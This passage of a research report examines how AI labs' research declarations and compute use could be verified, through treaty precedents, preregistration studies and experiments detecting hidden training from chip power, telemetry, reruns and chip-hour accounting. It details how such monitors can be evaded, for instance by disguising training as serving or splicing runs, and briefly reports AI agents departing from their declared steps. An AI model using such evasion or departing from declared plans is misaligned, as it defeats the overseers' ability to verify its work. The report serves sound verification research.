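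An AI lab might have less reason to confess than a state would. Particles in Seoul revealed an experiment fifteen years after it took place, but a training run leaves no residue on a chip. If the lab had deleted its logs and its saved models, the verifier would probably have to rely on copies held elsewhere or on people who remembered the work.

### Iran's plan for centrifuge research

The closest precedent for checking research against a filed plan is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. Iran promised to "abide by its voluntary commitments" in its own long-term plan for enrichment and enrichment research. It was to submit the plan to the IAEA with its first declaration under the Additional Protocol.

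Iran and the other parties kept the plan confidential, but the Associated Press obtained it in 2016. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) then described its contents. For the first eight years, Iran would enrich uranium at Natanz with no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model. It could test newer models but could not accumulate enriched uranium by doing so. After each test with uranium, it had to mix the enriched product back in with the leftover uranium.

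The plan set the sequence for some of the research. Iran would spend a year on mechanical tests of the IR-8, its most advanced model. It would then test one machine with uranium, then three, then roughly ten, then roughly twenty, spending about the same time on each group. Tests of up to 30 machines would begin only after eight and a half years.

Inspectors could check nearly all of this by identifying and counting machines and measuring uranium, without having to decide why Iran wanted a better centrifuge. The negotiators had focused on how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb if it abandoned the deal. The early limits aimed to keep that time at twelve months or more, whatever Iran intended. The Institute estimated that it would fall to four months by the thirteenth year, as the plan let Iran expand.

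Despite this detail, people disagreed about what the plan required. *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) described it as voluntary and neither restrictive nor binding, while the Institute considered the plan's limits fundamental to the deal. Iran's production of centrifuges had to be "consistent" with the plan, but neither the plan nor the deal defined the word. By 2016 there was a dispute over spare parts, because Iran seemed to be making or seeking more components than it needed to replace broken machines.

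A formula for later years also left a loophole. Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units. If each advanced centrifuge could do up to 3.6 units a year, Iran could install 3,500 by the end of the thirteenth year. If each could do 5 or more, the limit was 2,500. At those rates, either limit allowed about 12,500 units a year. But the limit didn't fall below 2,500 for better centrifuges, so machines that did 6 units each would give Iran 15,000, a fifth more. A ceiling on an AI lab's chip-hours would have the same flaw, because better algorithms would let the lab do more with the same chip-hours.

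In its quarterly reports up to early 2019, the IAEA stated that Iran was conducting its enrichment activities in line with the plan. The United States left the deal in May 2018, but Iran continued to follow the plan for about another year. In May 2019 the agency reported that Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6 centrifuges, another advanced model. The plan provided for tests of only about twenty at that stage. The agency said that technical discussions about the centrifuges were continuing, and it did not accuse Iran of violating the plan.

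In September 2019 Iran announced that it would stop observing the limits on centrifuge research. Later that month, inspectors confirmed that it was using advanced centrifuges to accumulate enriched uranium, which the plan had ruled out. In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the agency lost much of its access.

Iran's case is encouraging evidence that a state can file a detailed research plan and inspectors can compare its work with that plan for several years. It is weaker evidence that inspectors would catch cheating, because Iran announced its main departure from the plan. Nobody knows whether the same checks would have exposed a hidden research programme at another site.

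The plan also could not stop Iran from learning. The Institute noted that the limits were meant to slow work on advanced centrifuges but still allowed progress in key areas. Once Iran abandoned the limits, it could use machines the plan had allowed it to test. An AI lab would likewise keep what it had learned if its agreement collapsed.

### The ban on simulating a bomb

Section T of the Iran deal comes closer to AI research because it banned a type of computing. As Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* (2017) explains, Iran promised not to design, develop, acquire or use computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices. Iran also needed approval from the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's parties, to work with some equipment that has ordinary uses, such as systems that detonate explosives at several points at once. The ban had no end date.

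But Section T did not require Iran to declare any past work or equipment. In September 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters that "our tools are limited" for verifying Section T. He said Iran had promised in other sections to submit declarations, place activities under safeguards or ensure access, but had made no such promise in Section T. He said more guidance from the deal's parties would be helpful.

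Opponents of the deal took this as an admission that the agency could not verify the ban. Their most careful argument was that inspectors had no baseline. If Iran had declared the location and use of the relevant equipment, inspectors could have visited and checked. Without that information, they had to wait for evidence that something was wrong.

In *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, Blanc (2017) replied that verification was already under way. The agency's August 2017 report listed Section T among the commitments it was still verifying and monitoring. According to Blanc, the agency believed it could do 90 to 95 per cent of the work with its powers under the Additional Protocol, and no case had yet arisen that those powers could not handle. If one did, the deal gave the agency broad rights to demand access, and a refusal could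 eventually bring back sanctions. Blanc also noted that nobody had credibly accused Iran of breaking the ban.

Amano and Blanc could both be right. Blanc argued largely from the agency's legal powers, while Amano was also concerned with the information inspectors had to work from. A right to enter any building is useful once inspectors know which one to enter, but it is less useful for finding a computer simulation, which can run almost anywhere. Both Blanc and the Brookings commentary relied heavily on intelligence agencies to supply the first clue, and an AI verifier without declarations would probably have to rely on them too.

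According to the Brookings commentary, an Iranian declaration would have been a valuable source of extra confidence. Blanc expected any such declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and thought intelligence more reliable. But if a false declaration is itself an offence, even a misleading one can help inspectors who later find an undeclared item.

The agency's technical managers also wanted the parties to agree on exact specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc feared that this would effectively license Iran to work just below the thresholds. A verifier for AI would face the same choice with its list of critical resources. Vague entries are likely to lead to disputes. Exact entries make a breach easy to establish, but labs can also use them to work out how to avoid one.

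The main advantage of Section T was that it left little room for argument about purpose. Oil exploration laboratories also use systems that detonate explosives at several points, as Blanc notes. Inspectors who found one would ordinarily have to ask what it was for, but under Section T they would only have to ask whether the Joint Commission had approved it. According to the Brookings commentary, this would be extremely useful for confronting a government, since any unapproved use would be a breach whatever Iran said about its intentions. The approach suits work that few honest researchers need to do, and would be much harder to apply to fine-tuning a language model, which thousands of them do.

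### Yearly forecasts from chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons partly by purpose. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research. Even then, it is exempt only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", which gives inspectors something to measure.

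The Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest rules apply to Schedule 1, a list of nerve agents and other chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A state may hold up to a tonne of these in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. If it makes them at the single small facility that the convention allows for this work, it must declare, at least 90 days before each year begins, how much of each chemical it expects to make there and why. The verification rules direct inspectors to check that the state declared the quantities correctly and kept within the tonne, but not to check the stated reasons.

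Schedule 2 covers chemicals that could help make weapons but also have some commercial uses. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks, for example, but it is also an ingredient of mustard gas. At least 60 days before each year begins, states must declare the production, processing and consumption planned at plants above certain thresholds. They must declare any additional activity planned later at least five days before it starts. An AI agreement would need a very similar amendment rule, which suits fast-moving work much better than the nuclear protocol's yearly update.

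Inspectors at these plants compare actual quantities with the declared ones and look for Schedule 1 chemicals that should not be there. They also have to verify that nobody has diverted chemicals to prohibited activities. This depends on what the chemicals are used for, but inspectors can check much of it by accounting for the quantities. An ink factory needs a fairly predictable amount of thiodiglycol, so a large surplus needs to be explained.

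An AI verifier could treat surplus chip time the same way, but would still miss discoveries that take very little computing. The chemical rules have a similar gap for small-scale research. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes does not have to be declared, although that much nerve agent could kill many people.

The schedules can also fall behind the chemistry. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, no schedule listed that family of chemicals. The convention already banned its use as a weapon, but states did not have to include it in their yearly forecasts. They agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, decades after Soviet chemists developed them. New AI methods appear every month, so a verifier would need to be able to update its list of critical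 resources without waiting for a treaty conference.

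## How often honest researchers depart from registered plans

Several of the states that filed incomplete declarations had something to conceal. Most AI labs presumably would not, but their researchers would still change their plans, and a check that flagged nearly all of them would be little use. Nobody has measured how often researchers at AI labs depart from their plans. The nearest figures come from medicine and psychology, where researchers often register a study by filing a time-stamped plan before it starts. Anyone can later compare the plan with the published paper.

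"Honest" here means only that nobody suspects these researchers of registering one study to hide another. Some of them may have changed their plans to get more impressive results, but a verifier looking for disguised projects would still have to count them all as honest.

### The gap between plans and papers

The plan for a clinical trial lists its outcomes, the things the researchers will measure, such as patients' blood pressure after six months. The most important are the primary outcomes, and the rest are secondary. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they took the latest plan they could find from before the trial began and searched the paper for every outcome the plan listed.

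Across the 67 trials, researchers correctly reported 76 per cent of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the 818 planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new. Fifty-eight of the trials had at least one undeclared discrepancy.

The TARG Meta-Research Group pooled 89 similar comparisons by other teams in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023). Nearly all concerned medicine, and none was newer than December 2019. The group estimated that 29 to 37 per cent of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Results varied so much that another such comparison could plausibly find anything from 10 to 68 per cent.

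*Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared 27 of the early studies that earned a badge from the journal *Psychological Science* for registering a plan with the plans themselves. It checked six points: the hypothesis, variables, sample size, rules for excluding participants, procedure and analysis. Only two studies followed the plan on all six. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* (2023) started from 459 plans and covered many more studies, but looked only at hypotheses. Researchers had dropped a planned hypothesis in 52 per cent of the studies assessed on that point, and added one in 57 per cent.

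| Comparison | What the raters compared | Studies with at least one difference |
|---|---|---|
| TARG review | Primary outcomes | 29–37% |
| TARG review | Secondary outcomes | 50–75% |
| *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* | Hypotheses | 60% |
| Goldacre and colleagues | All outcomes, ignoring declared changes | 87% |
| Claesen and colleagues | Six aspects of the study | 93% |

These samples differ in many ways, but much of the spread probably comes from how much the raters compared. The research declaration sketched earlier has seven fields that a verifier could check against records. If an honest project had a 10 per cent chance of departing from each field, independently of the others, 52 per cent of honest projects would depart from at least one. The verifier therefore partly determines the share of honest projects flagged by choosing how many fields to check. The earlier illustration,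 in which 30 per cent of honest projects were flagged, is about right for a check on one or two main commitments and far too low for a check on everything.

### What researchers disclosed

A researcher who announces a change does roughly what a lab does when it files an amendment, but usually after the work is finished. Trial researchers rarely announced changes. In the trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked, researchers declared only 14 per cent of the outcomes they had added. The TARG group estimated that researchers disclosed a discrepancy in between 4 and 19 per cent of the studies whose outcomes had one.

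Psychologists were more forthcoming. Of the 25 studies in which Claesen and colleagues found deviations, one disclosed all of them, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none. Researchers were better at reporting changes to a simple number. Six of the 11 studies that missed their planned sample size fully disclosed it, compared with only five of the 18 that departed from their planned analysis. An AI lab might similarly notice that it had exceeded its limit on chip time but forget to mention an extra test.

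Claesen and colleagues asked the authors about the deviations. Some had changed the analysis because journal reviewers suggested it, and some had made typing errors in the plan. Others had left out details they considered too obvious to mention, such as removing duplicate entries from the same IP address.

Researchers also had little reason to be careful, because few people checked. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34 per cent of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 misreported trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter. Sending reviewers information about each study's registration may not be enough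 either. The TARG group mentions a trial in which this had no detectable effect on discrepancies.

Amending plans promptly could cut the share of honest projects flagged from 30 to 3 per cent only if labs reported about nine in ten of their changes, and these figures make that earlier assumption look optimistic. Labs would have stronger reasons to report changes than these researchers did, especially if a job scheduler held up undeclared work, but they would have to report a much larger share of them.

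### Harmless changes and substantive ones

One psychology team planned to test 80 children and tested 81 by mistake. The team disclosed this, and Claesen and colleagues counted it as a deviation. The mistake matters less than replacing the main outcome of a drug trial, but both add one to the count of studies that departed from their plans.

Cummins and colleagues give an invented example of a more serious change. A diabetes trial registers the average change in patients' blood sugar as its primary outcome, but the paper reports the share of patients whose blood sugar fell below a threshold. This may make the drug look much better, even though the measurements are the same. In the same example, the researchers enroll 212 patients instead of 300 because recruitment is slow, which looks like a larger departure but may be entirely defensible.

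One sign of a self-serving change is that it makes a result statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it. The TARG group estimated that 49 to 66 per cent of outcome discrepancies favoured significant results. This suggests that some researchers chose outcomes to suit their findings, but also that many changes did not favour significant results. The hypotheses that the psychologists added or changed were not clearly more likely to produce significant results than their other hypotheses.

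Registering a plan also doesn't seem to prevent this sort of selection. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, matched 193 registered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones. The registered studies had larger samples, but the two groups had similar effect sizes and similar rates of significant results. If researchers had been trying different analyses until one gave a significant result, registration apparently hadn't stopped them. A filed declaration that nobody checked might have just as little effect on an AI lab.

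Sorting changes by type is more useful than counting them. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, compared early and late versions of the registry entries for 150 trials. They split each outcome into elements, such as the measuring instrument and the time of measurement, and recorded whether each element had changed or had only become more complete. The most common difference, found in 66 per cent of outcomes, was that the later version added whether researchers would treat the result as a number or a category. In 34 per cent of outcomes, researchers had changed the time of measurement.

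A verifier of AI research could make the same distinction between adding a detail that the plan left out and changing one that it specified. Additions aren't always harmless, though, because a team that decides how to score a result only after seeing the data has kept the freedom that the plan was supposed to remove.

### Plans too vague to check

Claesen and colleagues began with 38 plans and had to set aside 11. For four of these, they couldn't establish which document was the final plan. The other seven lacked some basic item, most often the statistical analysis. When a remaining plan was vague, they gave its authors the benefit of the doubt, which they concede was unfair to researchers who had written more precise plans.

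They also cite a review by Heirene's team of 20 registered gambling studies. For 41 per cent of the items it scored, the team could not tell whether the researchers had followed the plan. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* covers 134 registered articles that stated a hypothesis. For 80 of them, the original registration contained no hypothesis, and for another 13 it contained a different one.

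Clinical trials have had official registries for more than twenty years, and the plans registered there are vague too. Ying and colleagues checked 538 outcomes that researchers had registered before their trials began and found that 87 per cent were incompletely defined. The registry had a separate box for the time of measurement, but researchers entered most of the other elements of an outcome's definition as free text.

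Better forms seem to help. All seven of the plans that followed a template had enough detail for Claesen and colleagues to use, although seven is a small number. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, studied 300 plans and found that more comprehensive templates usually produced plans that another researcher could carry out. They found no improvement over time, so practice alone may not be enough. (Heirene's team did see some improvement between 2017 and 2020.)

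For an AI verifier, this supports using a form with separate fields, like the one sketched earlier, and returning incomplete declarations before work starts.

### Whether two people see the same deviation

Ying and colleagues report that two human raters, before settling their differences, agreed 95 per cent of the time on whether anything about an outcome had changed. They agreed between 80 and 96 per cent of the time on what kind of change had occurred in each element.

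The 95 per cent agreement is less impressive than it looks. About 84 per cent of the outcomes had changed, so two raters who each labelled that share "changed" at random would still agree 73 per cent of the time. Both raters also saw the same language model's assessment, which may have made them more likely to agree.

They also had an easier task than most, since they were comparing two versions of the same registry form. Claesen and colleagues compared plans with papers and found that authors often changed their terminology, for example from "racial prejudice" to "racial bias". The two raters started with eight points of comparison but dropped two because they could not interpret them consistently.

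The researchers who ran the psychology studies then reviewed the ratings. In response, Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of the 162 judgements, in 11 cases withdrawing an accusation of an undisclosed deviation. In some cases the raters had misread the plan or missed a detail in the paper. The two sides still disagreed on eight judgements, six of them about sample size. Several of the original researchers thought a difference of a few participants was too small to count as a deviation.

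An agreement could prevent that dispute by setting a tolerance, such as 5 per cent on chip time. Disputes over whether a lab had pursued the same research question would be harder to prevent. The psychology raters' mistakes are also a good reason for the verifier to query a lab before recording a discrepancy against it.

Goldacre and colleagues took between one and seven hours to check each trial, with a second researcher verifying the first one's work and a senior academic then repeating it. They know of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they reported. If research declarations took as long to check, 1,000 of them would take between 1,000 and 7,000 hours.

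### Language models as checkers

Ying and colleagues tested whether language models could do this work faster. Their software used three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini, and took the majority answer. It found 97 per cent of the outcomes that human raters said had changed, and 95 per cent of the outcomes it flagged had changed. It also found 96 per cent of the outcomes that researchers had dropped and 98 per cent of those they had added. GPT-4o took about 96 seconds and cost $0.30 per trial, though people needed another 27 minutes to check its response.

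The false alarm rate is harder to see, because only 132 of the 821 outcomes compared were unchanged. The published rates imply that the software flagged about 35 of those 132, or roughly a quarter. Suppose the same software checked 1,000 fields from AI declarations and labs had changed only 100 of them. It would flag 97 of the changed fields and about 240 unchanged ones, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better, but a verifier would need to measure this before relying on them.

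Smaller models have done less well on a related task. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well openly available models could tell whether a registered outcome and a reported one were the same. On a scale that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.75 and a vote among three scored 0.78. The figures from Ying and colleagues work out to about 0.96 on this scale, though their task and data were different. Verifiers still have a reason to consider small models, which could run on a sealed machine at the lab.

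RegCheck, the tool that Cummins and colleagues built, compares a plan with a full paper. The user chooses what to compare, such as sample size or exclusion rules. For each item, the software finds the most relevant passages in both documents and gives them to a language model, which labels the item "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence". The user can click through to the quoted passages. The software judges each item separately, so a mistake about the hypothesis doesn't affect the label for the analysis.

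As of July 2026, Cummins and colleagues had no accuracy figures for RegCheck. They say it often catches deviations they had missed, but accept that such impressions can't replace a proper evaluation. Evaluation is difficult partly because experts disagree about what counts as a deviation, so there is often no correct answer to score against. They therefore plan to test whether RegCheck agrees with human raters as well as the raters agree with one another. They will also test it on artificial documents containing planted inconsistencies.

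A verifier could do the same by planting known departures in sample logs. It should also fix the models, instructions and settings in advance. Cummins and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding or removing a colon in the required answer format changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A lab and a verifier using their own versions of the software could easily get different lists of discrepancies from the same records.

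### Registration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have for several years discussed registering their plans. In *Preregistering NLP research*, Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed questions that language-processing researchers could answer before a study, and favoured having reviewers assess the plan before the work begins. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) presents arguments for and against the practice, and *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) discusses it for predictive models.

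A few machine-learning researchers have tried registering their plans. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) reports that major conferences had held several workshops that accepted only registered studies. But it is hard to find a study that measures how closely machine-learning researchers keep to such plans. The nearest substitute may be the experiment by Oota and colleagues, in which AI agents working on short tasks often departed from their own declared steps.

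*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* also notes that researchers can't know a model's final training settings in advance, because they usually adjust them many times before the model works well. The paper suggests registering the method for choosing the settings instead. An AI lab could declare that it will try up to fifty combinations within stated ranges and keep the one that scores best on a named test. A verifier could check that against a log, and the lab wouldn't need an amendment for each attempt.

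### Applying the figures to AI labs

Comparing plans with logs would give different results from comparing them with papers. Some of the deviations in psychology were only gaps in the write-up, and a log would show that the researchers had followed the plan. But a log would also show the failed attempts and abandoned analyses that papers omit. AI researchers run so many small experiments that logs would probably reveal more deviations than they ruled out, so a verifier might see more than these studies found.

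AI projects also change faster than clinical trials, which may keep the same protocol for years. Frequent amendments should reduce discrepancies. In the TARG review, comparisons with the latest version of a registration tended to find fewer primary-outcome discrepancies than comparisons with the original, though the difference could be due to chance. But each amended plan is written with more knowledge of the results.

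The threat of losing access to its chips could make a lab report changes more carefully than a psychologist who risks, at worst, an embarrassing letter. It could also give the lab a stronger reason to keep its plans vague.

The figures for company research are somewhat encouraging. The TARG group found that industry-funded studies were between 9 and 39 per cent less likely than others to have an outcome discrepancy. Ying and colleagues note that sponsors outside industry may lack the staff to check their registrations, which could partly explain the difference. AI companies could certainly afford such staff.

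A lab could quite cheaply measure how often its own researchers depart from their plans. It could register fifty ordinary projects, with no penalty for departures, and ask two people from outside each team to compare the plans with the logs. It would be best to do this before any agreement takes effect, because afterwards labs would write their plans with the check in mind.

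## Experiments on declared computing work, and accounting for the rest

A lab could log a training job as work for customers, or leave it out of the log. Researchers have started to test whether outsiders can detect either without relying on the lab's records, by measuring the chips' electricity use, repeating some of the work and adding up the chip time. These methods look promising for large jobs but weak for small ones.

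### A monitor that knows only the declared work

Tom Kimpson's experiment in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* is the closest to a declaration check. Kimpson clamped a probe around the cable feeding one H200, a data-centre AI chip, and recorded its supply current for 23.4 hours. The operator controls the software on the chip but can't touch the probe.

In the scenario, the operator declares three activities: reading users' prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Training is prohibited. The check has five steps:

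1. The verifier records the current while the chip does only declared work. This recording is the reference.
2. Software cuts it into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers, based on how the current fluctuates and not on how large it is.
3. A statistical model learns what declared windows look like, and scores any new window by how unlike them it is.
4. The verifier sets an alarm threshold using further recordings of declared work, so that about 5 per cent of those windows exceed it.
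5. The probe then runs continuously, with a new window starting every second. Three windows over the threshold out of five in a row set off an alarm.

Kimpson disguised training in five ways, such as alternating it with serving (answering users), running it beside serving as a second process, and varying its timing. The model had never seen any of these disguises, or any training at all, but it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared serving in episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor caught all 188 that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. (An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, probably because of the episode before.)

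The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It served for less than half an hour, with no alarms, but so short a test can't rule out a true rate of about six an hour while serving. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, inspectors of a large data centre with a monitor on each of 10,000 chips would get about 1,100 alarms an hour.

### Detectors that learn from prohibited work

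Most earlier experiments instead trained a classifier on labelled examples of model training and other work, then used it to identify which of these a new recording resembled.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) also put a current probe on a single H200 and recorded 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

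*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that chips report about themselves, such as temperature and memory use. Across nine types of chip, its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. The method needs no extra sensor. However, the operator's software handles the readings, so the method would need secure hardware to stop the operator from faking them.

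Both classifiers did worse against some disguises they had not been trained on. The hardest disguise to detect mixed small updates to a few added weights with a lot of ordinary serving. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught it 43 per cent of the time, and Gargiulo and Kulp's caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that checks for the brief dip in power when a model's weights are updated, which raised their detection rate to at least 98 per cent.

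A monitor that models declared work doesn't need examples of every disguise, because it checks only whether the chip is doing what the operator declared. To go undetected, hidden training has to look like this operator's declared serving, which is harder than just not looking like training. Kimpson also trained a classifier on the same chip. It too caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the half hour of serving, while the monitor that models declared work raised none.

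The difference was bigger with classifiers from elsewhere. Kimpson ran both published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. One labelled all the declared prompt-reading as training. The other made few such mistakes but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. A verifier could not have predicted from the classifiers themselves which error each would make.

Kimpson's approach depends entirely on the reference. If the recording leaves out a permitted activity, the monitor may raise alarms almost constantly whenever the chip does that activity, and the verifier will soon notice. Other faults trigger no alarms. If training gets into the reference, for example, the monitor can stay silent during both declared work and hidden training. A verifier should therefore supervise the recordings, as nuclear inspectors watched the calibration of the vessels at Rokkasho,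 and later test the monitor with work known to be training. One recording session isn't enough, because in a rough check, a monitor using a short reference from a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of serving on other days.

### Training or serving, but not the reason for training

Kimpson tested only one chip and one model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Kimpson also didn't test the disguise that had caused problems for the earlier classifiers, and the operator in the experiment didn't adjust its disguises in response to the detector, so a determined lab might well hide its work better than this operator did.

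For research declarations, a more basic limit is that the check can distinguish training from serving but not one research aim from another. The two labs that fine-tune the same model on the same exercises would draw practically the same current. The monitor would probably also miss the lab that ran programming benchmarks instead of its test for faked results, because both consist of a model generating answers and would look like serving.

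It is also unclear how the method could work on chips where a lab has declared training. The reference would have to include training, and when Kimpson added enough ordinary training to it, the monitor stopped flagging a separate training run. The current also doesn't show whether a model learned anything, since a run that computed every update and then discarded it set off the monitor just as a real one did.

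Such a monitor would therefore be most useful on chips that a lab says it uses only to serve customers. If the monitor prevented training on those chips, the lab would have to train on the chips it had declared for research, where the verifier can compare plans with logs.

Detecting a large training run may not require a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a whole data centre's supply. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, which makes the total power rise and fall. Software that followed this rhythm as it drifted found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. Over a full day, the software still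 detected at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, and in small-scale trials the disguise nearly doubled or more than tripled the computing needed for the same result.

These figures come entirely from simulated power data. The simulated data centre ran four smaller training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs in the background, with or without the big run. The software was meant to detect one dominant run, and an eight-chip project would have been part of the background noise.

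### Repeating a sample of the work

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's job into two parts, much as nuclear inspectors check that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. The first is to check that declared computing work happened as described and followed the rules. The second is to show that there was no large undeclared use of computing, either on known chips or in hidden data centres. The system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a violator would choose whichever part was easiest to evade.

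To check declared computing work, the verifier can repeat some of it. During a training job, the lab saves snapshots of the model. The verifier picks two neighbouring snapshots at random, starts from the earlier one, runs the declared code on the declared data and checks whether the result matches the later one. For serving, the verifier feeds a random sample of the recorded prompts to the declared model and compares its answers with the recorded ones. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a small cluster that the verifier supplies and operates, while the lab controls what information leaves the building.

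The match will rarely be exact, because chips introduce small random differences. The verifier has to allow some error, but not so much that a false record passes. In some training experiments, the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

A lab could also invent a record. It might join the first half of one training run to the second half of another, so that only the stretch at the join is false and a random sample would probably miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend testing every stretch with checks that need little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's weights. A lab might also write "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data. To counter this, the verifier can require the code to have the structure of ordinary training, and check that the model has memorised its most recent examples best, as trained models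 usually have. Most of these defences are rules of thumb, and Baker and colleagues accept that someone may find a way to evade them.

Repeating a lab's declared work would help check its research declaration. For example, a rerun could reveal that a lab trained on something other than the 200,000 programming exercises it declared for a repair. Two labs that both used the declared exercises would both pass.

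### Adding up the chip time

Once the verifier knows which declared jobs are real, it can do compute accounting, which means adding up the time those jobs needed and comparing the total with the time the chips were running. Any large remainder could be hidden work. The calculation depends on the reruns, because without them a lab could fill the gap with jobs that never happened. A lab might also claim the same job twice, so the verifier has to look for duplicates.

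The simplest version assumes that the lab works efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. According to Baker and colleagues, it ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, and about 50 per cent is common in training. A small error in this figure matters a great deal. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips, which provide 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the verifier assumes 50 per cent utilisation:

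- If the lab actually achieves 55 per cent, it can finish a full month's declared work in 91 per cent of the time. That leaves it about 655,000 chip-hours that the verifier thinks are accounted for.
- If an honest lab achieves only 45 per cent, 720,000 of its chip-hours look unexplained.

Baker and colleagues suggest helping inefficient labs reach the assumed efficiency, which would reduce false alarms but might mean giving technology to a rival.

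Another version estimates the number of operations from the power the chips draw. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this method on an A100, an older AI chip. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, mainly with the number format the chip used and less with the numbers themselves. Even when the format of the declared work was fixed, the energy per operation varied twofold. A lab could therefore do its declared work in a way that uses less energy and spend the saved energy on hidden work, while the metered total remained plausible.

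Two things limit the hidden work: the energy the lab can save and the chip time it has left. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. Each declared operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and each hidden one as little as 0.51. As a share of the chip's capacity for declared work, the two limits are:

- energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16, where 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws when it isn't computing
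- time: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16, because hidden work in a simpler number format can run twice as fast

In the worst case, the meter readings can't rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done if it had spent the whole period on declared work. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since there may be no single schedule that achieves all of it. Actual runs with matching energy use hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity, which is still a large share.

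Declarations make the meter more informative. If the verifier can rerun the declared work and measure its energy, the limit falls from 1.16 to 0.34. But this works only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to check that from outside. With further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power, the limit falls to 0.059.

A third version compares the pattern of power use or network traffic over time with the pattern expected from the declared job. It could catch some errors that comparing totals would miss, but nobody knows how easily a lab could fit a job into less time while keeping its pattern.

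### Eight chips among ten thousand

Running eight of the cluster's 10,000 chips for a month takes 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.08 per cent of the total for the month. One of the labs' ten-day fine-tuning runs takes 1,920 chip-hours, or 0.03 per cent.

An accounting system that accounted for 99 per cent of the cluster's time would be far more precise than the examples above, but it would still leave 72,000 chip-hours unaccounted for, enough for 37 such runs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham give no figure for a whole data centre. If their best limit of 0.059 applied to every chip, the unexplained capacity would equal that of 590 chips.

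Baker and colleagues designed their system to find projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They left out small-scale use partly because checking it would intrude on many more people. An agreement that restricts research also has to consider work that uses only eight chips, which their system was not designed to find.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates that eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations in two large models. Barnett listed 36 improvements to pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training a language model, and estimated the hardware used for each from the paper that introduced it. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, was first trained on one machine with eight older chips. Barnett estimates that those chips together had less than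 a tenth of the speed of a single H100.

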